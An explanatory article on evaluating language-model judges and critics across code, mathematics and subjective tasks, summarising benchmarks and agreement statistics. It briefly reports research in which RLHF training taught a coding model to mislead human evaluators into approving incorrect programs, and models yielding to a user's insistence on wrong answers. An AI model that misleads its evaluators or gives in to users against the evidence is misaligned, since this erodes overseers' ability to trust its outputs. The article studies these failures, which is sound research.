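# How reliable language models are as critics of code and mathematics compared with subjective tasks

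## What is a model critique, and how is its reliability measured?

A model critique is an assessment of a response to some task, made by a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It can be a score, a preference between two responses, or a paragraph describing flaws. Developers use critiques to rank models, to pick the best of several drafts, and to provide feedback for training the next model. People can do this too, but they are slow and expensive. A model that scores or ranks responses in place of a human rater is called a judge.

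Whether model critiques are more reliable on code and mathematics than on translation, chat or questions of harm depends a lot on the critic's task and on what counts as doing it well. Many users trust critiques more on code and mathematics, which is understandable because whether a program works is less a matter of opinion than whether a translation is good.

### The jobs of a critic

In an example from *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023), Heather buys two packs of razors. Each pack holds four razors and costs $4, the shop has a buy-one-get-one-free offer, and she has a $2 coupon. How many cents does each razor cost? PaLM-2-L, a Google model of the time, calculated that two packs cost $8, the coupon reduces this to $6, and each of the eight razors therefore costs 75 cents. But the second pack is free, so Heather pays $2 in total, or 25 cents a razor.

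A critic's most basic job is to find that flaw. When the researchers had PaLM-2-L check the answer, it wrote that the solver had overlooked the free pack and judged the answer "incorrect". A critic can also score the answer. *CRITICEVAL* (2024), which compares models as critics of nine kinds of task, has a rubric (a written list of criteria) that allows a slightly below-average mark for a solution with a minor error and a wrong result. On its scale of 1 to 7, the razor answer might get a 3. A critic can also compare the answer with a second one that arrives at 25 cents, or correct it by taking the free pack into account.

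Critiques can themselves be graded. Suppose another model wrote that the razor answer is wrong because it subtracts the coupon twice. The verdict is right, but the answer subtracts the coupon only once. A careful grader would mark this critique down, while a test that scores only verdicts would give it full marks. The benchmark of Luo and colleagues is a test of that kind, since it compares the critic's final "correct" or "incorrect" with the known truth. *CRITICEVAL* includes the grading of critiques as a separate task, called meta-feedback.

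A model can be better at judging whether an answer has a flaw than at explaining the flaw. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to do both. They found no clear sign that the written critiques caught up with the yes-or-no verdicts as the models got larger. They took this to mean that even the large models had relevant knowledge that their critiques left out. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a judge that returns only a verdict and a probability for each possible label. The verdict may well be right, but it comes without an explanation that the user can check.

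In the razor example, PaLM-2-L critiqued its own answer. This is self-critique, as distinct from critique of another model's output. Luo and colleagues argue that a model aware of a flaw should not have produced the flawed answer. That doesn't always hold, since PaLM-2-L did catch its own mistake here, and checking a finished answer is a different task from writing one. Still, the argument is a good reason to measure self-critique separately.

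### What counts as a good output

A critic needs criteria, and these vary by task. The criteria below mostly follow the rubric that *CRITICEVAL* gave to its human raters.

| Task | A good output… | Usual way of marking |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | carries over the whole meaning, adds nothing, and reads naturally | human opinion |
| Summarisation | stays faithful to the source and covers the request concisely | human opinion |
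| Question answering | is factually right, clear, and solves the problem | an answer key for multiple choice, otherwise human opinion |
| Chat | is relevant, accurate, readable and detailed enough to be useful | human opinion |
| Harmlessness | gives no help with harmful aims, leaks nothing private and shows no bias | human opinion |
| Mathematics | reasons without error to the right result | comparison with a known answer |
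| Coding | does what the problem asks | running tests |

Mathematics and coding are the standard examples of verifiable tasks, whose outputs a procedure can mark right or wrong. For mathematics, Luo and colleagues checked whether the final number equalled the known answer. For code, they ran unit tests, which feed a program inputs and check its outputs.

In a subjective task, the mark depends on human opinion about quality, and careful raters can differ. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a story about a king called Steve, whose setting a model summarised as a medieval kingdom. The critique, which the example lists as helpful, was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, Minecraft. Another careful reader might find the omission trivial, and no procedure would settle the disagreement. But some responses are clearly poor. One of the chat questions in *CRITICEVAL*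 is "How do I make escargot?", and the response, which got a 2, explains only how to keep snails in the refrigerator overnight. It's hard to imagine anyone arguing that it deserved a 6.

Whether a task is verifiable depends on more than its subject matter. Luo and colleagues used the multiple-choice form of a question-answering dataset so that a program could mark the answers. If the same questions asked for free-text answers, someone would have to read them. Likewise, tests can show whether a program gives the right outputs, but whether its code is pleasant to read is a matter of opinion.

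Marking procedures are sometimes wrong too. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), human raters judged 98.1% of 215 answers to mathematics and reasoning problems correct after a strict scorer had marked them wrong and a more lenient, content-based scorer had marked them right. A critic that correctly approved those answers would have looked unreliable under the strict scorer.

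### Truth and human opinion

A critique can be judged against the truth (whether the flaw exists and the response is in fact wrong) or against human opinion (whether people agree with the verdict or rate the critique highly). The two standards mostly give the same result on easy items, but they can differ widely.

*CRITICEVAL* includes a critique by GPT-3.5-turbo of an answer to the question "How do I detail a car?" Detailing a car means cleaning it thoroughly, but the answer tells the user to remove the fuel tank, the doors and the interior, and then to start dismantling the engine. The critique praises the clear, well-organised steps and suggests adding advice on microfibre towels. It doesn't mention that the steps would take the car apart instead of cleaning it. Three human raters gave this critique a 6, a 5 and a 4, perhaps because it looks like a good critique. *Plausibility as Failure*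 (2025) describes how human evaluators of model answers sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and so overlooked errors.

This happens on code as well as on subjective tasks like chat. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people approve of. They trained a small coding model with a stand-in for human approval, then asked students with Python experience to judge whether its programs were correct. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. After the model was trained, the share of its programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. The rate at which students approved incorrect programs rose by 18.3 points. The models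 were small and the evaluators hurried, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to other settings. But even though every problem had a full test suite, the students' judgments were a poor guide to whether a program would pass it. A finding that a model agrees with people about code is therefore weaker than a finding that it is right.

Human labels can also be wrong. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had two models check news summaries for content that the article did not support. Two people then rejudged cases in which both models contradicted the dataset's human label. They sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from another. Scored against the original labels, all of those model verdicts would count as mistakes. However, both judges were co-authors and could see the models' reasons, which may have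 swayed them. Their judgments are also still opinions, although a summary's faithfulness to its source is closer to a matter of fact than the quality of its style.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a judge should consider first whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then whether people would like its style. Instructions come first because a true statement can be useless. "1+1=2" is a worse reply to "What is the capital of Spain?" than "Barcelona", which is wrong but at least attempts an answer. The benchmark applies this principle to pairs of responses in which one is objectively right and the other wrong. The order seems sensible for questions that have a correct answer, but it helps less with two faithful translations of a poem, where style is most of what's left to judge.

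The choice of standard can change which judge looks better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges on both JudgeBench and MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons labelled with human preferences. On MT-Bench, excluding pairs that people called a tie, Llama 3.3 70B matched the human choice 84% of the time and MiniMax M2.7 83%. But on JudgeBench, MiniMax chose the correct response in 87% of pairs and Llama in 66%, where guessing gives about 50%.

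### Accuracy, F1, Spearman and kappa

Accuracy is the share of items on which the critic's verdict matches the label. It is easy to understand, but what counts as a good score depends on the test. Judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the pair, so *CRITICEVAL* shows each pair in both orders and gives credit only if both verdicts are right. Random guessing would therefore score 25%.

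Accuracy also flatters a lazy critic. If 90% of responses are fine, a critic that approves everything is 90% accurate and finds nothing. F1 deals with this by combining two figures. Precision is the share of the critic's alarms that are real flaws, and recall is the share of real flaws that set off an alarm. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the result sits closer to the weaker of the two. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports a judge whose "hallucinated" label had a precision of 0.80–0.84 and a recall of 0.51–0.56. Its alarms were usually right, but it missed nearly half of what it should have caught. F1 works out at between 0.62 and 0.67.

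For scores on a scale, Spearman correlation measures how similarly two raters order the same items, from 1 for the same order to -1 for the reverse. With no ties it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If people give four responses 7, 5, 4 and 2, and a judge gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the order is identical and the correlation is 1. If the judge swaps the top two, it falls to 0.8. The first judge gets a perfect result even though all its marks are too low. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, also reports the average size of the judge's errors. It separately checks whether the judge and humans agree on who passes, since a judge can rank exam answers very well and still fail the wrong people.

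Cohen's kappa measures agreement on categories, after subtracting what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose people and a judge mark the same 100 translations, and each calls 94 good and 6 bad.

| | Judge: good | Judge: bad |
|---|---|---|
| People: good | 89 | 5 |
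| People: bad | 5 | 1 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 translations, but most of that agreement would be expected by chance. Two raters who each assigned 94 "good" labels and 6 "bad" labels at random would both say "good" 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the time and both say "bad" 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 88.72%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. The judge missed five of the six bad translations. If the labels had been split evenly between "good" and "bad", the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

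Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement in such cases. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. Observed agreement was 84.2%, but kappa was only 0.042. They recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and was 0.881 for the same data. However, one evaluator never used the "community" label, while the others used it four and six times, so at least one evaluator disagreed every time the label was used. The low kappa reflected this real disagreement, though with so few cases its confidence interval ran from -1 to 1.

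The check of 215 answers described earlier supports the same conclusion. Two of its raters agreed on 84.0% of the outputs they both rated, with a kappa of 0.38 and an AC1 of 0.82. A third rater reviewed their 16 disagreements and sided with the first rater on 14 and the second on one. The second rater had also passed 12 of 27 control answers that both automatic scorers marked wrong. The AC1 would have hidden the problem with this rater. Because a critic's purpose is to find bad items, reporting kappa together with the number of bad items seems wiser than switching to a statistic that gives a higher score.

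Comparisons between kappa and raw agreement also need care. Norman and colleagues write that 85% agreement on MT-Bench amounts to a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the difference to chance agreement of roughly one third, but that level of chance agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Most of the gap between 0.78 and 0.48 probably comes from ties, which their 85% leaves out. None of these measures has a natural pass mark, because people also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

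A judge can be consistent with itself and still disagree with people. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency across repeated runs, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.289. It also had the strongest bias towards one position of all 21 judges, and a fixed bias can make verdicts repeatable. Written reasons that support a verdict don't reliably show that it is correct either. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judge's reasons supported its verdict in 65.8% of the cases where that verdict contradicted the human labels.

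## What happens when the same models critique nine kinds of task?

Lan, Zhang and colleagues ran 35 models as critics on nine kinds of task in *CRITICEVAL*, a benchmark first released in 2024 as *CRITICBENCH*. When the models critiqued answers directly, they did worse on mathematics and code than on the other tasks. Yet *CRITICEVAL* is a common source for the belief that model critiques are more reliable on code and mathematics. It concludes that "evaluating textual critiques in math reasoning and code tasks is more reliable", which is easy to misread because it refers to grading critiques that another model has written.

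### How the benchmark works

Five of the nine tasks are subjective: translation, chat, question answering, summarisation and harmlessness. The other four are two versions each of mathematics and coding. In one mathematics version the solver reasons in words, and in the other it writes a short program to calculate the answer. In one coding version the critic sees only the program, and in the other it also sees the results of running it.

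Each task has about 100 inputs from existing test sets. The coding problems, for example, come from MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python exercises. Models ranging in size from about 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 answered the questions. GPT-4 then gave each answer a provisional mark from 1 to 7, which human annotators reviewed and adjusted. The researchers kept a weak, a middling and a good answer to each question. For every task except coding with execution results, they added a fourth answer that was either correct or polished over several rounds.

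The critics scored and critiqued single answers (the benchmark calls this feedback), compared pairs of answers, corrected answers, and graded critiques. The critiques they graded came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two smaller models trained specifically to write critiques, Auto-J-13B and UltraCM-13B. Three people also rated each of these critiques from 1 to 7, and the average rating served as the standard.

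When the critic gives a numerical score, the benchmark reports its Spearman correlation with the human scores, multiplied by 100. For comparisons it reports the share of correct choices, and for corrected mathematics and code it reports the share of answers that pass. Lan and colleagues had GPT-4 mark written critiques from 1 to 10 by comparing each one with a reference critique, whose own mark they fixed at 8. A critique can score above 8 if GPT-4 rates it above the reference.

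In one example, a user asks for cool music from the 1920s, and the response suggests "King of the Jazz Band" and "In the Mood". The reference critique points out that "In the Mood" dates from 1939 and that the other title isn't a recognisable song. Qwen-72B-Chat, a strong open model of the time, accepts both titles in its critique and recommends adding more context about them. GPT-4 gives Qwen's critique a score of 2.

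GPT-4 also drafted the references. Annotators then revised them, changing about 25% of the feedback, 35% of the comparisons and 48% of the corrections. They started from drafts partly to reduce costs and partly because, in a trial, annotators who wrote critiques from scratch had overlooked obvious or severe problems. For mathematics and code, GPT-4 was given the known solution when it wrote the draft, which matters for both halves of the result.

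### The results by task

The table gives the average over the models for each task.

| Task | Written feedback (1–10) | Scores for answers (correlation × 100) | Written comparison (1–10) | Choice between answers (% right in both orders) | Correction | Grading critiques (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4.43 | 31.14 | 3.78 | 18.28 | 5.31 out of 10 | -2.93 |
| Chat | 5.09 | 20.60 | 4.97 | 32.60 | 5.66 out of 10 | 1.80 |
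| Question answering | 5.20 | 30.75 | 5.05 | 27.67 | 6.42 out of 10 | 13.50 |
| Summarisation | 4.76 | 28.93 | 4.63 | 37.12 | 5.99 out of 10 | 0.54 |
| Harmlessness | 5.12 | 25.04 | 3.97 | 19.35 | 7.51 out of 10 | 2.71 |
| **Average of these five** | 4.92 | 27.29 | 4.48 | 27.00 | 6.18 out of 10 | 3.12 |
| Mathematics, in words | 3.55 | 22.56 | 2.80 | 12.42 | 29.36% pass | 19.63 |
| Mathematics, by program | 3.35 | 27.80 | 3.05 | 14.98 | 24.98% pass | 22.73 |
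| Code, with execution results | 3.07 | 13.38 | 2.74 | 7.72 | 32.20% pass | 25.50 |
| Code, without them | 2.77 | 10.37 | 2.80 | 10.33 | 29.50% pass | 24.38 |
| **Average of these four** | 3.19 | 18.53 | 2.85 | 11.36 | 29.01% pass | 23.06 |

The claim that grading is more reliable on mathematics and code is based on the last column, where all four of those tasks have higher figures than all five subjective ones. If the order of the nine tasks were random, this would happen once in 126 times. The two mathematics tasks share datasets, and so do the two coding tasks, so it may be fairer to count each pair as one task, which makes the chance one in 21. Either way, luck is not the most likely explanation. Four of the five subjective figures lie between -3 and 3, which means that the average model's ranking of those critiques was almost unrelated to the human ranking.

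Question answering, at 13.50, is the exception among the subjective tasks. Its questions come from three common-sense datasets with answer keys, so a critique of an answer can be plainly right or wrong there too. That would fit the idea that critiques are easier to grade when the question has a definite answer, although one task is weak evidence.

On written feedback the difference runs the other way, and it is remarkably consistent. In the appendix of *CRITICEVAL*, every one of the 35 models has a lower average on mathematics and code than on the five subjective tasks. (Averaging those test-set scores gives 5.53 for the subjective tasks and 3.30 for the others, which doesn't quite match the 4.92 and 3.19 in the table. The table may average a different set of models or items. The gap is there in both.)

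The split is much less clear in the scores that critics gave to answers. The two mathematics tasks average 25.18, close to the subjective tasks' 27.29, and both mathematics tasks beat chat. Code pulls the average down, at only 11.88. So the summary "worse on mathematics and code" is right for written critiques, but for scoring answers it mostly reflects the result for code.

Llama2-70B-Chat corrected answers better with human-checked feedback than with its own. It fixed 42% of the mathematics and code answers, up from 5%, and its mark on the subjective tasks rose from 5.54 to 7.11 out of 10. The two gains can't be compared directly because one is in a pass rate and the other is in a mark. Annotators removed direct mentions of the known solution from the human-checked feedback, but someone who knows the right answer can still write much more specific advice.

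### How a comparison score can fall to 11

An average of 11.36% is well below the 50% that a coin flip would score when picking the better of two answers. The average can be this low because of the double check described in the previous section, in which the critic sees each pair twice, with the order reversed, and gets credit only if both choices are right.

Suppose a judge can tell which answer is better in 11 of 100 pairs and picks whichever answer comes first in the other 89. If it saw each pair once, in a random order, it would be right about 56 times. *CRITICEVAL* shows it each pair in both orders and requires both choices to be right, so it scores only 11. Likewise, the 27% on subjective tasks could belong to a judge that would be right about 64% of the time if it saw each pair once. The gap between 27 and 11 is real, but comparing 64 with 56 may give a better sense of its size.

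The wording of the question can lower scores further. In the benchmark's translation example, the critic can choose either translation or answer that neither is significantly better, but this third answer never earns credit when the label names a winner. A critic that picked one of the three options at random would score about 11%.

Some pairs are also close in quality. In one, the task is to translate into Chinese a sentence about the composer Milhaud's suite for clarinet, violin and piano. The first translation turns the clarinet into a flute, and the second turns it into a trombone and the suite into a quartet. According to the reference, the first is slightly better. Lan and colleagues' human annotators scored 60.67% on the comparison task, and GPT-4 scored 57.33%. UltraRM-13B, a reward model (a model trained to output a single quality score), rates each answer separately, so the order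 of the answers can't affect its ratings. It scored 54.67%, well ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo's 40.67%, even though the two were about equally good at scoring single answers. This suggests that the comparison figures depend a good deal on sensitivity to order.

### Why grading looked easier on mathematics and code

The graders saw each critique alongside a human-checked reference critique of the same answer, so their job was closer to marking an exam with an answer key than to judging the critique on its merits.

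To measure how much the references helped, Lan and colleagues took them away from four models. GPT-4-turbo's correlation with human judgments fell from 66.18 to 47.26, Qwen-1.5-72B's from 38.97 to 22.35, and Claude-instant-1's from 36.88 to 19.88. GPT-3.5-turbo's correlation was already low and fell only slightly, from 17.28 to 16.38. The average human level was 79.03.

The references probably help more on mathematics and code, where the critic that wrote them knew the solution and there is often one decisive mistake. A grader then only has to check whether the critique names the same mistake as the reference. For a chat response, the reference is one of many reasonable lists of complaints.

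In one question-answering example, a user asks for a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk soup, and gets an endless list of chopped vegetables. The critique to be graded is a single sentence stating that the recipe is not provided. GPT-4 gave this critique an 8 without a reference, but a 2 when given a reference critique that also covered the repetition, the irrelevance and the missing instructions. The researchers regard the 2 as the better mark.

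That preference is debatable because the critique does name the main problem. Someone who only wanted to know whether the recipe was usable might prefer the 8.

The coding results suggest the same thing. The average model's scores for programs correlated with people's at only 11.88, but its grades for critiques of programs correlated at 24.94. The reference probably explains the difference, since models that can barely tell a good program from a bad one are unlikely to judge critiques of programs well without help. However, the test without references covered all the tasks together, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between 23.06 and 3.12 would remain without them.

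A second cause may be that the critiques of mathematics and code varied more in quality, which would make them easier to rank. The four models that supplied the critiques also have scores for written feedback, which give a rough idea of the spread.

| Model that wrote the critiques | Five subjective tasks | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.09 | 7.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.90 | 4.34 |
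| Auto-J-13B | 5.03 | 3.18 |
| UltraCM-13B | 4.88 | 3.17 |

The gap between best and worst is 3.21 points on the subjective tasks and 4.36 on mathematics and code. *CRITICEVAL* shows how much spread can affect correlation. GPT-4's scores for answers correlated with people's at 63.54 overall, but at only 16.84 among the correct or polished answers, which mostly deserve similar marks. If the same thing happened with critiques, grading them looked easier on mathematics and code partly because most models critique those tasks so badly, which widens the spread.

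The rubric may add to this, because annotators marked answers in mathematics and code on correctness alone but had to weigh five criteria for chat. Two people can agree on all five and still combine them into different scores. For example, the response about 1920s music received a human score of 5 out of 7, although both of its suggestions are wrong. A critic that noticed the errors and gave it a 2 would have lost marks for disagreeing with people.

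The samples are also small, with 60 critiques to grade for each task, or 72 for mathematics. With 60 critiques, a grader that guesses will get a correlation between about -25 and 25 on the benchmark's scale 95% of the time. Averaging over many models reduces this noise only to a limited extent, because they all graded the same critiques. The difference between 19.63 for mathematics in words and 25.50 for code with execution results therefore means very little.

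Finally, the averages include many weak graders. On the test set, the nine models with 6 or 7 billion parameters had an average grading correlation below 8 across all tasks, whereas GPT-4 reached 62.90, so an average of 3.12 on subjective tasks doesn't show that GPT-4 was useless there. The appendix breaks down each model's grading only by the quality of the answer under critique, not by task. GPT-4's overall figure doesn't show how well it graded subjective tasks either. That figure probably pools all nine tasks, so a grader could do fairly well by rating critiques of chat above critiques of code, which tend to be worse, even if it couldn't tell a good chat critique from a bad one.

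This uncertainty affects the written feedback scores too. GPT-4 produced those scores by grading critiques against references, the same job the average model did so poorly on subjective tasks. Lan and colleagues checked GPT-4's marks for written comparisons and corrections against human marks on 450 critiques. The correlations were high, at 70.27 for comparisons and 82.10 for corrections, but these figures also combine the tasks.

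### Why writing critiques looked harder

The choice of questions is the most serious problem with the other half of the result. The researchers wanted answers with a variety of flaws, so for mathematics and code they kept only questions that some 70-billion-parameter models had answered incorrectly. They didn't filter the other tasks this way. Twenty of the 35 critics had 34 billion parameters or fewer, and many of them probably couldn't have solved these questions themselves. A fair comparison would need easy as well as hard mathematics, or translations too difficult for a 70-billion-parameter model.

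GPT-4's scores support the view that difficulty matters a lot. Its written feedback averaged 8.09 on subjective tasks and 7.53 on mathematics and code. This gap of 0.56 points was the smallest of any model. Llama2-70B-Chat had the largest gap, at 3.39 points (5.63 against 2.24). On a separate development set, GPT-4's gap was almost the same, at 0.62.

GPT-4 was marking its own work against references that it had drafted, which surely helped it to some extent. But GLM4, a Chinese model without that advantage, scored 8.15 on the subjective tasks, slightly more than GPT-4, and only 6.67 on mathematics and code. If GPT-4's lead were mainly due to favouritism, it should have appeared on translation and chat as well. The simpler explanation is that GPT-4 was better at mathematics and code. Most of these questions are easy for the leading models of 2026, so the large average gap is a poor guide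 to how those models would do.

The reference critiques are also harder to match on mathematics and code. A model critiquing a mathematical answer had to work out what was wrong, and its critique was then compared with one whose writer had seen the solution. On chat and question answering, the reference writer had no such advantage, although annotators could look up facts online. Lan and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4's drafts influenced the annotators on these more open-ended tasks. Both effects would widen the gap in written feedback, the second because a GPT-4-like critic could more easily match a reference that GPT-4 had influenced.

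The written feedback score also may not measure reliability in the ordinary sense. When human annotators did the critics' jobs, their scores for answers agreed with the labels better than GPT-4's did (67.69 against 63.54), but their written feedback scored only 5.61, against 7.84 for GPT-4. When the researchers counted the types of fault in both sets of critiques, missed errors made up 21% of the faults in the human critiques and 18% in GPT-4's, while criticisms of correct content made up 11% and 16%. The human critiques were shorter and less complete, but they contained fewer mistakes. A user deciding whether to trust a criticism might therefore prefer them, even though the benchmark gives higher scores to more thorough critiques.

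None of this explains the whole difference. The critics also did worse on code when scoring answers and when choosing between them, and neither measure involves references or GPT-4's marking. Critics that could see the results of running the program still had a correlation of only 13.38, compared with 10.37 for those that couldn't, and they were slightly worse at choosing between two programs. It seems that many models of that period weren't good at judging code, at least when the problems were hard for them. Consistent with this, models were slightly less successful at correcting mathematics and code with their own feedback than with none.

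### Later tests of judges across tasks

In more recent work, models mostly score or compare answers. These studies can therefore test whether models judge mathematics and code worse than other tasks, but not whether they grade critiques of mathematics and code better than critiques of other tasks.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as judges of answers to five categories of question. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, answered 20 questions per category three times each, giving 60 answers per category. Nine people and both judges scored every answer from 0 to 100. The judges used a rubric covering correctness, instruction following, relevance, clarity and any constraints on the writing.

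The results below are Pearson correlations with the average human score. Like Spearman correlation, Pearson correlation runs from -1 to 1, but it measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman depends only on their order. The average error is the typical distance between the judge's score and the human score, in points out of 100.

| Category | Correlation: LLaMA-3-8B | Correlation: Qwen2.5-7B | Average error: LLaMA-3-8B | Average error: Qwen2.5-7B |
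|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 | 35.95 | 17.32 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 0.130 | 25.52 | 18.34 |
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 0.678 | 25.79 | 19.46 |
| Instruction following | 0.462 | 0.154 | 24.64 | 16.39 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 0.132 | 26.64 | 21.71 |

Mathematics was LLaMA's worst category and Qwen's second best. Two judges of similar size, scoring the same answers with the same rubric, would lead to opposite conclusions about whether mathematics is easy to judge. The estimates are quite uncertain because they rest on 60 answers. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about -0.23 to 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.29 to 0.67 for Qwen, and the true ranges are probably wider because the answers come in threes. Still, a difference this large is unlikely to be pure chance. LLaMA gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, so erratic scoring doesn't explain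 the difference either.

LLaMA scored answers an average of 23 points higher than people did across all categories, and its largest errors were on mathematics. A model as small as this GPT-2 gets most sums wrong, so LLaMA may have made large errors there by giving passable marks to confident wrong answers. This is a guess, because Tiwari doesn't report the direction of the errors for each category.

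The results for subjective tasks are just as hard to summarise. Both judges did badly on writing, but they also did badly on reasoning, where answers are usually right or wrong. Human disagreement can't easily explain the low figures for writing either, because the scores of any two of the nine people correlated at 0.967 on average. That very high correlation may simply reflect how bad the worst answers were. It also covers all 300 answers together, so people may have agreed less about writing on its own. Because the answers came from such a weak model, the study also can't show how these judges would handle the subtler mistakes of a good one.

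JudgeBench, the benchmark of right and wrong answers from the previous section, has no subjective tasks, so it can't test the split by itself. Norman, Rivera and Hughes compared judges' performance on it and on the chat comparisons of MT-Bench, and the result again depended on the judge. Llama 3.3 70B was better at judging chat than correctness, while MiniMax M2.7 showed hardly any difference between the two.

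## Why is a mistake easier to confirm in some tasks than in others?

Grading a critique takes less work than writing one, because the writer has to search an answer for flaws, while the grader only has to check whether a flaw someone else has named is really there. How much work this saves depends on the task. This helps explain how the models in *CRITICEVAL* could write poor critiques of mathematics and code but still grade such critiques fairly well.

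### Producing, finding and confirming

Three kinds of difficulty are easy to confuse: producing an answer, finding a flaw in it, and confirming a flaw once someone has pointed it out. Saunders and colleagues provide good examples because they trained their models on several artificial tasks as well as on summaries.

One of these tasks is 3-SAT, a standard computer science problem in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Each clause joins three conditions with "or", so it fails only if all three are false. In one example with nine variables, the model set a and f to false and g to true, and the critique was that the clause "not g, or f, or a" fails. Confirming this means looking up three values. Finding the clause without help means checking the clauses one at a time, which is tedious but takes no insight. Producing a correct answer is hard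 because nine variables allow 512 combinations, every extra variable doubles that number, and no known method is fast on all formulas.

Another task is adding two six-digit numbers. For 505,579 + 900,050, the model answered 1,505,629, and the critique was that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. A reader can confirm this by adding 5 and 9 to get 14 and checking that the column to the right, which has only zeros, carries nothing over. But finding the wrong digit in the first place more or less means doing the sum again. Quicker checks catch only some errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Working out the last digit is enough to reject 138, but not 137.

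A summary of a story about King Steve, for example, left out that the story is set in Minecraft. To find this flaw, a critic has to read the story with the summary in mind and notice what the summary omits. The omission is quick to confirm, but readers may disagree about whether it matters.

| | Producing an answer | Finding a flaw | Confirming a named flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formula | Hard, and much harder with more variables | Check the clauses one by one | Look up three values |
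| Six-digit sum | Easy | About as much work as the sum | Usually one or two columns |
| Summary | Read the text and write a few sentences | Read the text and compare | Quick to see what is missing, but its importance is a matter of opinion |

A grader can therefore quickly tell true critiques from false ones on the formula and the sum. On the summary, the grader can quickly check whether a critique of the form "the answer should mention X" is right that X is missing. Almost any such critique would pass that check, because every summary leaves out most of the text. The grade depends on how much X matters, which the grader can judge hardly any better than the critic.

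Even with the formula, a flaw is easier to confirm only if someone has already named it. Confirming that an answer has no flaws means checking every clause. A grader who wants to know whether a critique missed a worse flaw also has to search for one, though a reference critique, as in *CRITICEVAL*, removes most of that work.

Computer scientists use the term NP for problems in which a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, lets a checker confirm an answer quickly. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls a language model's task "ideally verifiable" if a checker can judge the output efficiently given some extra context, which the paper compares to a certificate. A named flaw or an answer key plays a similar role. The comparison is loose, as the paper acknowledges, but it shows that ease of checking depends on what the checker has been given as well as on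 the task.

Some mistakes are also easier to confirm than others within the same task. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, used logic puzzles with clues about, for example, which pet the Dane owns. For each wrong answer, a program calculated the fewest clues needed to rule it out. In each of twelve pairs, two questions shared the same puzzle and clues, but the wrong answer to one could be refuted with a single clue, while the wrong answer to the other took between 4 and 16. A scripted user then insisted on the wrong answer for three turns. By the end, eight models with reasoning switched off had accepted it in 6.4% of conversations when one clue refuted it and in 29.7% when several were needed.

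Many of these models couldn't solve the harder questions. They gave in to the user 35.5% of the time on those they couldn't solve and 3.5% of the time on those they could. When Yang and colleagues ran two of the models again at maximum reasoning effort, neither gave in on any of the harder questions. The experiment measures resistance to a pushy user, which isn't quite the same as skill at critique, and twelve pairs is a small sample. Still, it suggests that a model with enough time to think can overcome this kind of difficulty in checking.

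### Do critiques help people find flaws?

If confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, people should find more flaws when they start with a list of possible ones. Saunders and colleagues tested this on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They asked contractors to write as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some contractors worked alone, and others also saw up to eight critiques written by a language model. The summaries came from the model, from people summarizing honestly, and from people who deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot.

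People found about 50% more flaws with the model's help, without spending much longer on the task. They edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. Among summaries that the model had written, the share in which people found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

The planted flaws are a good test of whether people accepted suggestions that merely sounded plausible, because the people who planted them knew what was wrong. Participants found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who planted the flaws also judged the other critiques, and found 71% valid with help and 73% without, so help barely reduced accuracy. But participants with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and the largest increase was in minor critiques.

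Grading critiques of summaries may be no easier than grading the summaries themselves, which counts somewhat against the hope that critiques are easier to judge than answers. When contractors compared two critiques, they agreed with one another about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two summaries. This is perhaps to be expected, because ranking two valid critiques is largely a question of which flaw matters more.

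### What models can tell but not explain

To compare a model's verdicts with its written critiques, Saunders and colleagues measured three abilities on one scale:

- **Generating:** the average quality of a single answer from the model.
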